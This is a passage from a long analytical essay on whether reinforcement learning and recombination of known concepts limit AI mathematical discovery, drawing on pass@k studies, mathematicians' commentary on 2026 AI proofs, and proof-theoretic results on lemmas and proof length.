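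The starting models further complicate the inference. Most had already learned from reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, which its developers had trained with reinforcement learning, so they aren't strictly base models and their limits don't come from human text alone. The mathematical experiments by Yue and colleagues bear more directly on the question because they mostly start from true base models.

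### More uncertain words, more uniform answers

Wu and colleagues also measured variety using entropy, which is zero when a model always makes the same choice and grows as its choices spread more evenly. They sampled 32 answers per question and computed the entropy of the next token, averaged over each text, and the entropy of the final answers.

In every comparison, training made the final answers less varied. ProRL's average accuracy rose from 54.5% to 65.4%, while the entropy of its answers fell from 1.30 to 0.66, roughly like going from four equally common answers to two. But its token entropy, which measures uncertainty from token to token, rose from 0.44 to 0.52. Token entropy also rose for DAPO-32B, but it fell for the other three trained models.

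So a model can vary its wording or its reasoning more and still reach fewer distinct answers, which means token entropy can be a misleading measure of exploration. This is weaker evidence that training removes unusual solutions, because when a question has one correct answer, a model that gets it right more often will usually give more uniform answers. Two different proofs with the same final number also count as one answer.

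Wu and colleagues had earlier gone further, arguing on theoretical grounds that this kind of training can never raise the entropy of the output. That is false even for the ideal optimum. If a base model gives one wrong answer 90% of the time and each of two correct answers 5% of the time, deleting the wrong answer leaves the correct ones at 50% each and raises the entropy from 0.39 to 0.69.

A different test bears more directly on the worry about improbable proofs. Wu and colleagues took reasoning that two stronger models, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4, had written for the test questions, and measured its perplexity before and after training. On AIME 2024 questions that neither ProRL nor its starting model solved, the perplexity of Claude's reasoning rose from 8.76 to 14.91. Training therefore made this reasoning less likely, whereas making it more likely would have supported the view.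 Some of the rise may be due to style, since the perplexity of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, which resembles what the starting model had learned from, rose only from 1.82 to 2.20.

### What a teacher adds, and where there is none

Both groups found a way to expand the range of problems a model could solve, and both used new material from outside the model. Yue and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a version trained on DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning, a method called distillation. The distilled model scored well above the base model along the whole pass@k curve.

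Wu and colleagues trained the same model on the same problems in two ways, either by predicting worked solutions or by DAPO. On Minerva, DAPO did better with one attempt per problem, solving 41% against 36%. With 256 attempts, the model trained on worked solutions solved 67% of the problems and the DAPO model 55%, compared with 63% for the model before either kind of training. Across six sets of problems, training on worked solutions never reduced the number of problems solved, while DAPO reduced it on four.

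This is good evidence that the models had room to learn more, and that reward alone wasn't enough for them to do so. But the approach is unpromising for finding proofs nobody has written, because they have no worked solutions to learn from.

Reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton make a broader argument of this kind in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), which Yue and colleagues cite. They say imitating people can make a system as competent as humans at many things but is unlikely to take it far beyond that. New theorems and scientific discoveries lie outside what people currently understand, so existing human data can't contain them. They conclude that systems should learn mostly from experience, by acting, seeing what happens and adjusting.

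The argument is that imitation imposes a ceiling on models and that training on reward can take them past it. RLVR is already a limited form of learning from experience, since the model learns from its own attempts. If Yue and colleagues are right, the ceiling remains under RLVR, at least with the usual method.

The comparison with Go helps explain why. A program playing against a copy of itself wins about half its games, so it always has successes to learn from, and it chooses among at most 361 points on the board. A language model chooses among many thousands of tokens at each step, and on a hard problem it may never succeed at all. Yue and colleagues suggest that the causes may be poor exploration of this vast space and the lack of repeated interaction with an environment that could produce new experience.

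Silver and Sutton's claim about what the data can't contain is also hasty if it covers combinations such as the Erdős–Sós proof. A model that learned the steps by imitation might combine them if the probability of doing so isn't too small.

### Lucky guesses and small models

A common objection is that pass@k overstates the ability of base models. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the correct one 64% of the time, and 8,192 would almost always include it. A model that often guesses could therefore outscore a more accurate one at large k without being able to solve more problems.

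Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, propose counting an answer as correct only if the reasoning is also correct. They call this measure CoT-Pass@K, where CoT stands for "chain of thought", the reasoning a model writes before its answer. Wu and colleagues report that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) does more to encourage correct reasoning by this measure.

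The difference can be large. Suppose a base model gets the right number in 1% of attempts but reasons correctly in only 0.01%. After 1,024 attempts, its pass@k is practically 100%, while its CoT-Pass@K is about 10%. A trained model that reasons correctly in 1% of attempts reaches practically 100% on both measures.

Yue and colleagues read the models' reasoning by hand for the problems most at risk of lucky guesses, those that a model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. The base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of its 25 such school word problems, and the trained model for 23 of its 25. On AIME, the base model had a valid solution for five out of six problems, leaving out one unclear case, and the trained model for four out of six. Lucky guesses seem to have helped both models about equally, though the AIME sample is tiny.

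Guessing can't account for the whole pattern, because the base models also pulled ahead on programming problems, where a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck. Guessing is a greater concern for the AIME results of Wu and colleagues, who drew up to 8,192 samples and acknowledge that with so many, even rare false acceptances can affect the count. The objection largely disappears for proofs written in Lean.

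The scale of the experiments is a bigger problem for the view. The pass@k comparisons used models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The main programming model that Yue and colleagues tested was trained for 832 steps on about 12,000 problems, and their own comparison of algorithms used 2,000 training problems. They explicitly leave open whether models trained at a larger scale would eventually overtake the base model. The title *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model* contradicts their conclusion.

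Someone who holds the view can reply that scale helps less than it seems to. If a proof needs moves with a probability of one in 1,000 each, a million times as many samples allows for only two more such moves. That is correct for a fixed model, but a better base model might give each of those moves a probability of one in ten. A proof with three of them would then take a thousand attempts instead of a billion, and an ordinary training run could find and reinforce it. Experiments on small models can't show which of these probabilities is closer to the truth for the much more capable models that now prove open conjectures.

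## The view that the bound lies in concepts

Those models have now settled enough open problems for mathematicians to ask what kind of mathematics they produce. In August 2026 several people who had looked at the results largely agreed that the models combine known techniques extremely well but don't invent concepts or build theories. Someone who holds this third view can accept all the new theorems and still expect some problems to remain unsolved until somebody invents a new concept.

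### Boden's three kinds of creativity

In *The Creative Mind* (1990), the philosopher and cognitive scientist Margaret Boden divided creativity into combinational, exploratory and transformational kinds, a distinction that helps make the claim precise.

Combinational creativity means putting familiar ideas together in an unfamiliar way. The disproof of the unit distance conjecture fits this description well. The conjecture is about how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart, and the disproof uses algebraic number theory, a mature subject from another part of mathematics.

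Exploratory creativity works within an established way of thinking to find out what it allows. Suppose we want to join every pair among a million points, using as few graphs as possible, each containing no triangles. One method labels each point with a 20-digit binary number. The first graph joins points whose first digits differ, the second joins points whose second digits differ, and so on, for a total of 20 graphs. In base 5, nine digits are enough. Each digit then needs two graphs, one joining points whose digits are neighbours on a circle of five and one joining points whose digits differ but aren't neighbours, which makes 18. Gowers (2026), in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, gives the general form of this improvement, from log₂n graphs to 2·log₅n. The construction hardly changes, but someone had to notice that it could be improved.

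Transformational creativity changes the rules, allowing ideas the old rules excluded. If the only numbers are 1, 2, 3 and so on, 2 − 3 has no answer, and searching them for longer won't produce one. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* (2026) uses this example to explain what mathematicians call theory building, saying that a calculator couldn't have done the subtraction before people developed the concept of negative numbers.

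In Boden's terms, the third view is that models are good at the first two kinds of creativity but have yet to manage the third kind. The three kinds aren't levels of difficulty, since a schoolchild can use negative numbers, while the number theory in the unit distance disproof takes years to learn.

### Theorems without new theories

In *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026), the mathematician Kasra Rafi and the security expert Bruce Schneier sort the AI results up to late August into two groups. Some are counterexamples to statements that people had been trying to prove. The others apply known techniques to problems where human experts either didn't know the technique or hadn't thought to use it.

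Their main example of the first group is the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns lists of n polynomials that turn n numbers into n other numbers. According to the conjecture, if a certain determinant, calculated from the polynomials' derivatives, is a nonzero constant, then a second list of polynomials reverses the first. To check a counterexample, you calculate the determinant and confirm that two different inputs give the same output, which no second list could reverse. Rafi and Schneier say that the AI's counterexample was quick to check but hard to find among a large number of possibilities.

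The unit distance disproof is their example of the second group. Most mathematicians expected the conjecture to be true and tried to prove it. Rafi and Schneier think an expert in algebraic number theory who had looked for a counterexample would probably have found one, but no such expert had a reason to work on the problem. A model that knows both fields can attempt the problem without such a reason.

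They call these results low-hanging fruit for AI because none of them required an extensive new theory, though they do count choosing the right direction and recognising an unexpected connection as forms of creativity. They had not yet seen an AI develop "a substantial new conceptual framework" to solve a problem. A single clear case would count against their view, and they are confident that models will someday produce one. They guess that this will happen "sooner rather than later".

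In *Surprising AI breakthroughs raise soul-searching questions for mathematicians*, a letter in reply, Henry Bradford shares their impression that the breakthroughs are clever recombination and not truly novel theory. He asks what happens to mathematics if this changes, and thinks the answer depends on what society values in the human intellect. The letter therefore adds a second mathematician's agreement more than a new argument. The same kind of case would overturn his premise but make his question more urgent.

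In *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026), Benjamin Collas of Kyoto University compares disproving a conjecture to pruning a branch that grew in the wrong direction. He says the other half of mathematics is deciding which definitions are worth making and which objects deserve names, and he wrote on 13 August that no system yet did this. He also cites a comparison of research ideas in which the models' ideas clustered around connections between existing areas and covered a narrower range than human papers did.

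A definition can matter more than the theorem it was made for. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis describes what he considers his brightest mathematical idea, which he published only as a preprint. He says the real innovation was the language that made its Theorem 0.5 possible, especially two of the definitions, rather than the theorem itself. Other mathematicians adopted that language, and it appears in a 700-page book on Garside theory, a branch of algebra that grew out of the study of braids. We would miss this contribution if we judged Bessis by the famous problems he had solved, and the public record of what AI has done in mathematics consists largely of solved problems.

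### Why reward might miss a good definition

Every possible definition is in a model's support, so the view needs a reason why training wouldn't make the good ones likely.

One reason is that a computer can check whether a proof is correct, but nobody has an automatic check for whether a definition is good. Suppose a model introduces a new property halfway through a proof. If the property makes the proof easier to finish, answers that use it will succeed more often, and the reward will reinforce it along with the rest of those answers. But if the property is valuable mainly because it would simplify fifty other proofs, the reward for this one is still 1, the same as for a clumsy proof that nobody can reuse.

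Developers could train another model to grade definitions, but Collas doubts that this would be enough. The grader would learn from notions that people already admire, but a notion's value depends on whether people can build on it, which nobody knows when they grade it.

This argument is better than the observation that models haven't invented a theory yet, because it gives a cause. But that cause is the reward, not the human text. A developer could reward a definition according to how many other problems it helps a model solve. That would be expensive, but nothing in the argument rules it out. Collas himself says he "would not bet against scale" and knows of nothing that forbids a system from proposing its own definitions. He thinks somebody would still have to recognise that a choice was good. If mathematicians adopted a system's definitions, that would refute his claim that no system chooses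 the definitions, but not his claim that somebody has to recognise a good choice.

### Gowers on counterexamples and the "nose"

Gowers published his post on 12 August, shortly after OpenAI announced solutions to ten major problems. He calls the results extraordinarily impressive. One of them solves the triangle problem above by showing that the number of graphs needed grows more slowly than log n, so labelling schemes of that kind are far from the best possible. Gowers had worked on this problem long ago and hadn't necessarily expected to see a solution in his lifetime. But he noticed that nearly all of the most famous problems that models had solved were settled by an example or a counterexample.

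He doesn't think models have a special gift for statements that something exists, since logical form is a poor guide to what mathematicians call an example. He compares two theorems:

- Ivan Vinogradov proved that there is a number N such that, for every odd n above N, there are three primes that add up to n.
- Efim Gluskin proved in 1981 that there is a constant c above zero such that, for every n, there are two n-dimensional normed spaces (spaces with a notion of length) whose distance from each other, on a standard scale, is at least cn.

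Vinogradov's result and Gluskin's both have the form "there is, for every, there are", but everybody regards the first as a theorem and the second as the construction of an example. Proving a general theorem also involves many existence problems, such as finding a stronger statement that makes an induction work. The first of Rafi and Schneier's two groups is therefore less well defined than it looks.

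Gowers's own explanation starts from two obvious strengths of models, their wide knowledge of mathematics and the speed that lets them make many failed attempts. They should therefore do best when the right method is to try lots of ideas, not necessarily new ones, until one works. Some ways of looking for an example fit this description, such as going through a stock of standard examples, choosing an object at random and showing that it probably works, or building one in stages so that each stage secures one more property. Other ways require judgement about whether you are making progress. You might leave most of the object unspecified and use the attempted proof to work out what properties it needs, or try to prove the opposite and study where the proof fails.

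He calls this judgement a "nose" for progress. It matters more the deeper the search goes. With ten plausible continuations at each step, a search of eight steps may be manageable, but one of 20 steps has 10²⁰ paths. A mathematician whose nose correctly rejects eight of the ten at each step has about a million paths left. For a model without this judgement, working a thousand times as fast adds only three steps to the search. Gowers suspects that models may so far have succeeded by methods a human would find hopelessly inefficient, on problems where the number of paths is still manageable for them.

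The evidence for this view is mostly informal. When Gowers discussed open problems with GPT-5.6 Pro, it often proposed approaches that seemed much less promising once he had thought about them. It would also report that it had reduced the problem to a narrower one, but these reports lost their appeal after the fifth without obvious progress. He says experts often react to an AI solution with amazement, then realise that the approach wasn't all that novel. Collas notes that the public figures are also incomplete, because OpenAI put the cost of a success at roughly $2,000 but didn't say how many attempts had failed.

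There is also some testimony against this view. In May, a model improved a bound in number theory for Gowers in under two hours. According to The Decoder's *Fields Medalist says ChatGPT 5.5 Pro delivered "PhD-level" math research*, one of the junior researchers involved called its key idea "completely original". Gowers (2026) wrote in *A recent experience with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro* that the episode made him raise his assessment of models by a fairly large amount. He had therefore already changed his mind substantially once before taking his August position, which he expected to become outdated quickly.

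He gives two reasons why a nose might not come automatically with larger models. Published proofs leave out the wrong turns, so they give a model few examples of people abandoning a bad direction. And a system that can try everything gains little from learning what to leave out. He suggests penalising a model in training for exploring too many dead ends. That would change the reward, as with definitions, while using the same human text.

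Much of this belongs with the second view, since having a nose means giving high probability to the right next step. But a nose is also relevant to concepts, because Gowers thinks it leads to surprising proofs that come from digging deeper into a problem.

Gowers says he would be convinced that models had reached that point by a proof as surprising to him as the 2016 solution of the cap-set problem. The problem generalises the card game Set. Each card has n attributes with three possible values, and three cards form a "set" if, on every attribute, they are all the same or all different. The problem is to find how many of the 3ⁿ cards you can lay out without a set among them. Before 2016, the best upper limit for large n was a fraction of the deck not much smaller than 1/n. The new limit was about 2.756ⁿ cards. With 1,000 attributes, this lowered the limit from about a thousandth of the deck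 to less than one part in 10³⁶. The method was completely different from anything Gowers had thought of trying, and a burst of work followed as people learned what else it could do.

This sign is demanding but usable, because it doesn't depend on anyone's definition of a concept. It has two weaknesses. The flurry of work takes time, so even a deserving proof wouldn't pass at once. And, as Gowers acknowledges, an idea that looks original may come from the training data. The Next Web's *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs* predicts that people will argue about where the idea came from when a candidate appears. The article also objects that others had made Gowers sound like a sceptic. That objection is partly fair, since he expects models to clear the hurdle, probably quite soon.

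### Sarnak's position after the Riemann proof

On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. This looked more likely than any other event to unsettle the view. Ten days later, Thể Thao & Văn Hóa's *Giáo sư Đại học Princeton Mỹ* (2026), a Vietnamese newspaper article, reported that Peter Sarnak, a number theorist at Princeton, saw the result as an achievement of cooperation between human and machine and no sign that machines could replace mathematicians. He said AI can only use its abilities by building on mathematical tools and structures that humans have made. He also distinguished verifying a result from proving it, and said that a result becomes a theorem only when people understand it and can explain it.

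A counterexample to the first of these claims is hard to name, because any model trained on human mathematics builds on human structures, whatever it invents. So does Sarnak, who didn't devise the zeta function or the complex numbers. The only counterexample would be a system that reached serious mathematics without starting from any human mathematics. Sarnak's other claim is about what deserves to be called a theorem. A proof with a clear explanation that mathematicians could follow would meet that standard, whoever or whatever found it.

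The Riemann proof could decide the matter for the other statements, but its readers don't yet know what is in it. James Maynard, a mathematician at Oxford, told Hindustan Times that it was too early to say how much of the proof was a deep theory-building breakthrough and how much used existing techniques.

### Problems that were supposed to need new concepts

The limit matters for finding solutions only if there are problems that known concepts can't solve. Mathematicians have been quite confident that such problems exist, and their best candidates were the hardest open conjectures. On 6 October OpenAI announced a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. Mathematicians had long expected that a proof would need new concepts, but Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that the proof instead uses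 hidden connections between old ones.

Supporters of the view can rightly call this another recombination, but it weakens their claim about what models can't reach. If experts believed that a problem needed a new concept and were wrong, the class of problems that do need one is smaller than they thought, and nobody knows how much smaller. The expectation was also loosely worded. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, Terence Tao said in March that mathematicians were pretty sure the Riemann hypothesis would take either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between two areas. Only the first would be beyond a model that can only combine existing concepts.

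Mathematicians may be bad at predicting which problems need new concepts and still be right that some do. For example, the equation x + 3 = 2 has no solution among the counting numbers. Open conjectures are different because their statements already use existing concepts, so a new concept usually provides a proof that people can find and follow. We rarely know in advance whether any proof of manageable length exists without it.

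### Applying the same test to human work

To show that an AI proof is "only" recombination, critics list its ingredients and find each in earlier work. The main reply is that most celebrated human mathematics would fail this test too. We can also find earlier sources for each ingredient of the human results that Gowers holds up as models of originality.

In 1981, Gluskin needed two spaces very far apart. Such a space is determined by its unit ball, the set of points at distance at most 1 from the centre. For each unit ball, he used the smallest convex shape containing the standard basis vectors, a handful of random unit vectors and the negatives of all of these. Two spaces built this way are very probably far apart. Gowers calls the idea beautiful and highly influential. But mathematicians had studied convex shapes since antiquity, and Erdős had made random choice a standard way of proving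 that something exists decades earlier. A critic who didn't know who wrote it could call it a novel application of a known technique.

The cap-set proof doesn't clearly separate conceptual breakthroughs from recombination either. It uses two tools that undergraduates learn, counting polynomials of low degree and comparing the dimensions of the vector spaces they form. Its original step was to see that these tools would work on that problem. If that step counts as a conceptual breakthrough for humans, a model that does something similar should get the same credit. If it is classed as recombination instead, then recombination includes the kind of breakthrough Gowers is waiting for.

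His sign survives this objection because he asks for surprise, hindsight and later use, not for ingredients that nobody has seen before. We can apply that standard to a proof without knowing who wrote it. Rafi and Schneier's version is easier to challenge, because few human papers would offer a "substantial new conceptual framework" either.

A fair comparison therefore requires knowing how often important human results introduce a lasting new concept. If the rate is one in 100 and AI matches it, 50 important AI results would include no such concept about 60% of the time, so finding none would be weak evidence that AI is less inventive. If the rate is one in 20, that chance falls to about 8%, and finding none would be stronger evidence. Nobody seems to have measured the rate. It is probably higher for the hardest problems, so their solutions are the best place to look.

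Defenders of the view can still say that humans collectively made every concept in the mathematical record, starting from none. That is true, and no model has done anything like it. But this compares thousands of years of human work with about a year of research by models, and individual mathematicians also start from what others have left. The comparison also depends on how finely we divide concepts into simpler ingredients. For example, mathematicians can define −1 as a pair of counting numbers, such as (2, 3), together with a rule for when two pairs are equal. Even this standard example of a new concept therefore looks like a combination of existing ones, unless a concept is more than an abbreviation for its definition.

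## How large a step is, and why the answer depends on it

Whether a new concept counts as a combination of old ones depends on how small the old ones can be. People who think recombination has almost no limit usually have very small steps in mind, such as single rules of logic, while those who think it is limited by the available concepts are thinking of whole techniques and theories. Both can be right about the same proof because they are dividing it into steps of different sizes.

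Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes is short enough to divide into steps of every size. In a slightly modernised version, we choose any positive whole number n and multiply the numbers from 1 to n to get n!. The next number, n! + 1, has a prime factor p. If p were n or less, it would also divide n!, so it would divide the difference between n! + 1 and n!, which is 1. No prime divides 1, so p is larger than n. Since this holds for every n, there are infinitely many primes.

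### Tokens

Written out like that, the proof takes roughly 100 tokens. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰ texts of this length. The closure of a set of steps is everything we can reach by combining them finitely many times, so the closure of the tokens contains all of these texts, including Euclid's proof, the same proof with n and p mixed up, and a great deal of nonsense. Like the support of a language model, this closure excludes no text.

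Measuring novelty token by token mostly measures differences in vocabulary. Aryal (2026), in *Studying proof data with proof theory*, trained a simple language model on mathlib, the main library of mathematics in Lean, written by hundreds of people. He then measured how improbable other proofs were under the model, in bits. A token with probability p counts as −log₂p bits, so a probability of one half gives one bit and a probability of one in 1,000 gives about ten. Proofs from a library written by OpenAI's models averaged 7.00 bits per token, against 5.15 for mathlib text that wasn't in the training data. But 76% of the gap came from names, such as the names of lemmas, and two proofs can take exactly the same steps under different names.

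### Inference rules

An inference rule lets us write a new statement given certain earlier ones. For example, if "p is at most n" implies "p divides 1", and p doesn't divide 1, then p is greater than n. A logic textbook lists a dozen or so such rules, all written by humans, and every step of Euclid's proof breaks down into them.

Barkeshli, Douglas and Freedman (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics*, describe the closure at this level. The process starts with the axioms, applies every rule in every possible way, adds the results to the collection and repeats. Every provable statement appears after finitely many rounds, along with an enormous number of worthless ones. In what they call their silliest example, the only rule joins two statements with "and". Ten statements give about 100 after one round, 10,000 after two and 10³² after five.

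In 1929 Kurt Gödel proved that this closure contains every logical consequence of the axioms, provided they are stated in first-order logic, as the axioms of set theory usually are. By his completeness theorem, if a statement is true in every structure that satisfies the axioms, the standard rules derive it from them in a finite number of steps. A new valid rule might shorten proofs, but it wouldn't add any theorems. So a model that uses only the textbook rules isn't cut off from any theorem, and at this level the view that recombination leaves almost no bound is correct.

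The "almost" is there because of Gödel's incompleteness theorem of 1931. Any consistent set of axioms that includes basic arithmetic, and whose axioms a computer can recognise, leaves some statements about numbers that can be neither proved nor refuted. Barkeshli and colleagues give Goodstein's theorem as an example. It concerns sequences that start with a number written as a sum of powers of 2, with the exponents written the same way. The first step replaces every 2 with a 3 and subtracts 1, the next replaces every 3 with a 4 and subtracts 1, and so on. Starting from 3, this gives 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0. Starting from 4, the numbers climb for an astronomically long time, but the sequence eventually reaches zero from every starting number. The usual axioms of arithmetic can't prove this, but those of set theory can.

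This limit applies equally to people and models that use the same axioms. Getting past it requires adopting a new axiom. A model can easily write one down, but it also needs a reason to believe it. Nearly all published mathematics fits within the usual axioms of set theory, so for most open problems there's little reason to suspect that this limit is the obstacle.

Length is a more practical problem. No formula that a computer could evaluate gives a maximum length for a theorem's shortest proof based on the theorem's length. If we had one, we could decide whether any statement has a proof by checking every text up to that length, but Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can decide this. *Compression is all you need* (Aksenov, Bodnia and colleagues, 2026) considers the possibility that Goldbach's conjecture (that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes) has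 a proof, but none shorter than 10¹⁰⁰ lines. Such a proof would be in the closure but too long for anyone to read.

The same goes for programs. A programming language is universal if it can express every calculation that any computer can carry out. Two instructions are enough, given a few registers that hold whole numbers. One adds 1 to a register, and the other subtracts 1, or jumps to another line if the register is already zero. Python is universal too, so the closure of its basic commands contains a program for every computable task, including tasks nobody has thought of. Some tasks, however, have no program at all. Turing proved, for example, that no program can always tell whether another program will eventually stop.

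A program that finds a prime above n takes a few lines of Python. In the language with two instructions, the programmer would first have to build subtraction out of repeatedly taking away 1, and then division out of repeated subtraction.

### Lemmas, techniques and theories

Euclid's proof uses three lemmas, which are statements already proved. They are that every number above 1 has a prime factor, that every number from 1 to n divides n!, and that a number that divides two others also divides their difference. If we can also use the axioms and the rules of logic, these lemmas add nothing to the closure, since we could have proved them anyway. But if we can only chain together lemmas from a fixed list, the closure is much smaller. For example, we couldn't prove from these three alone that every number has only one factorisation into primes.

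A technique is a method of proof that we can reuse on other problems. Euclid's technique of building a number that no prime on our list divides also proves other theorems. To prove that infinitely many primes leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4, we replace n! + 1 with 4·n! − 1, which itself leaves a remainder of 3. A product of primes that all leave a remainder of 1 would also leave 1, so at least one prime factor of 4·n! − 1 must leave 3. That factor is larger than n for the same reason as before.

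But the technique has limits. In 1988 the mathematician Ram Murty precisely defined a Euclid-style proof and showed that one can exist for the primes that leave a remainder of a on division by m only if a² leaves a remainder of 1. So there is none for the primes ending in 3, because 3² leaves a remainder of 9 on division by 10. There are still infinitely many of these primes, as Peter Gustav Lejeune Dirichlet proved in 1837 along with the general theorem. He used infinite series to study whole numbers, and his work helped to found a new field, analytic number theory.

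Whether old steps are enough to prove a theorem can depend on how large each step is. Dirichlet's theorem implies that infinitely many primes end in 3. A proof of this can't be built from Euclid's technique alone, but it can be built from the rules of logic.

If the steps are theories, the closure contains whatever we can prove by moving a problem from one existing theory into another, as in the disproof of the unit distance conjecture. Dirichlet's proof might count too, since a century earlier Leonhard Euler had used an infinite series to prove that there are infinitely many primes. There is no agreed list of theories or techniques, so at this level people can disagree about what the closure contains even when they agree on the mathematics.

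### What it costs to do without lemmas

We can always replace definitions and lemmas with small steps, but the proofs may become far longer. To remove a definition, we write out what it stands for. *The Network Structure of Mathlib* (2026) gives the example of powers, which are defined using multiplication, which is itself defined using addition.

Aksenov and colleagues calculated how long mathlib's entries would be if we expanded every reference, in both statements and proofs, until only primitive symbols remained. The expanded length roughly doubles with each layer. One entry of nine tokens expands to 2 × 10⁵⁴ symbols, and the longest reaches about 10¹⁰⁴. The entries as written typically have between 50 and 120 tokens, and don't get much longer in higher layers. These figures are only for the proofs in the library, and we would need a theorem about all possible proofs to rule out a much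 shorter proof from scratch.

Logicians call the use of a lemma a cut. If we have proved A, and proved C using A, the cut rule lets us conclude C and drop A. In Aryal's small Lean example, a ≤ b and b ≤ c give a ≤ c, which gives a ≤ c + 1. To eliminate the cut, we insert the proof of a ≤ c directly where we need it. Gerhard Gentzen proved in the 1930s that we can eliminate every cut from any proof in the standard systems of first-order logic.

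In that example it adds no length, because the proof uses a ≤ c only once. If a proof uses a lemma five times, we need five copies of the lemma's proof. In a chain of 21 lemmas where each uses the previous one twice, the expanded proof of the last contains about a million copies of the proof of the first.

Lemmas about all numbers can save much more than this. Suppose that 0 has some property N, and that if x has it, so does x + 1. We also have the ordinary facts about addition and powers of 2, and we want to prove that 65,536 has N. Without lemmas, we have to go from 0 to 1, from 1 to 2 and so on, for 65,536 steps. We can't skip any, because if we left out the step from 41 to 42, for example, everything we had used would also be true of the property "is at most 41", which 65,536 doesn't have.

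With lemmas, the proof is short:

1. Call x good if adding 2ˣ to any number with N gives another number with N. Then 0 is good, because 2⁰ = 1. If x is good, so is x + 1, because adding 2ˣ twice is the same as adding 2ˣ⁺¹.
2. So being good follows the same two rules as N, and we can repeat the construction. Call x good at level two if adding 2ˣ to any good number gives another good number. The same argument shows that 0 is good at level two, and that x + 1 is whenever x is.
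3. Define levels three and four in the same way. Each takes only a few lines.
4. Now work back down, starting from 0 each time. Since 1 is good at level four, 2¹ = 2 is good at level three. So 2² = 4 is good at level two, 2⁴ = 16 is good, and 2¹⁶ = 65,536 has N.

With a fifth level, by the same argument, a proof without lemmas would need at least 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ steps, a number with nearly 20,000 digits.

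Richard Statman in 1979 and Vladimir Orevkov in 1982 proved that this cannot be avoided in general. *Proof Theory of Quantifier Shifts* (2026) states Orevkov's result for a sequence of theorems numbered i = 1, 2, 3, …. The size of the proofs with cuts is bounded by an elementary function of i, but no elementary function bounds the size of the smallest cut-free proofs. An elementary function grows no faster than a tower of exponentials of some fixed height, such as 2^(2^(2^i)), which has height three. The smallest cut-free proofs eventually outgrow any such tower.

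*The Epsilon Calculus and Herbrand Complexity* stresses that this isn't caused by a clumsy way of removing cuts. There is an upper limit for each individual proof, which *Efficient elimination of Skolem functions in LK^h* (2019) gives as a tower whose height is the rank of the proof's cuts, a measure of how complex the lemmas are. In the example with N, each level of "good" nests one more definition inside the last, which makes the tower taller. Removing cuts lengthens proofs less dramatically in the simpler logic of "and", "or" and "not", without "for all". *Making proofs without Modus Ponens* gives the example of the pigeonhole principle, that n + 1 pigeons can't each have their own hole if there are only n holes. Its proofs grow polynomially with n with cuts and exponentially without them.

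Few proofs in practice come near these extremes. Aryal found that 74% of the cuts inside mathlib's proofs are used only once, so they organise the proof without shortening it. In every collection he studied, reusing the author's own intermediate claims could halve the length of at most 2.3% of the proofs. But he mainly counted claims inside single proofs and left the library's theorems in place, whereas Aksenov and colleagues expanded everything. The proofs of modern algebraic geometry would be impossible to write down without the definitions beneath them, even though removing one intermediate claim usually lengthens a proof only slightly.

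Aryal's comparison also gives some idea of how well models choose their lemmas. In a sample of 96 projects from OpenAI's library, 40% of the proofs were longer with their intermediate claims than without them, compared with 13% in mathlib. The models also achieved only 31% of the savings available from proving a repeated piece once and reusing it, compared with 73% for mathlib and 61% for research code written by humans. Excluding proofs that call automatic tools, the figures were 55%, 86% and 82%.

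This partly fits the third view, since the models proved the theorems but organised the proofs less well. The comparison with mathlib is slightly unfair, because reviewers there tidy up proofs before accepting them, though the gap with the research code remains. More seriously, Aryal's measure detects only identical repeats, so it misses the savings from a general lemma that a proof applies to different cases, as "good" does above. Lemmas of that kind can save the most.

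### From missing concepts to small probabilities

A model that lacks a concept may have to write a longer proof, and longer texts are generally less probable. At a probability of 0.99 per token, a 2,000-token proof has a probability of about two in a billion (29 bits), the figure given earlier. If doing without a lemma makes the proof ten times as long, its probability falls to about 10⁻⁸⁷ (290 bits). The missing concept in the third view then leads to the low probability in the second.

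This calculation exaggerates the difficulty of a longer route when the extra text is mostly repetition. A model may be able to copy a passage it has already written almost without error, so each copy adds few bits. The copies still take time and space, and no model can write 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ lines, however predictable each one is. The bits add up when the longer route requires new decisions, because the model could get each one wrong.

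A model can also define the missing concept. The definition takes bits to write, but it's worth including if it saves more bits than that in the rest of the proof. But Barkeshli and colleagues point out that every new name adds to the options at each step. The earlier search, with 20 steps and ten options at each, has 10²⁰ paths. If one definition reduces it to eight steps with 11 options at each, it has about 200 million paths. If a hundred definitions don't shorten the proof at all, the search still has 20 steps but now 110 options at each, or about 7 × 10⁴⁰ paths. So a model that invents concepts freely, without much sense of which ones will help, may make its search harder.

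### Measuring a proof by its hints

In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, Gowers suggests a measure of difficulty that accounts for both the decisions and the time. The measure, which comes from his research group at Cambridge, is called "Kolmogorov complexity modulo experts". The Kolmogorov complexity of a text is the length of the shortest program that prints it. Similarly, the difficulty of a proof is the number of bits in the shortest series of hints that would let experts reconstruct it.

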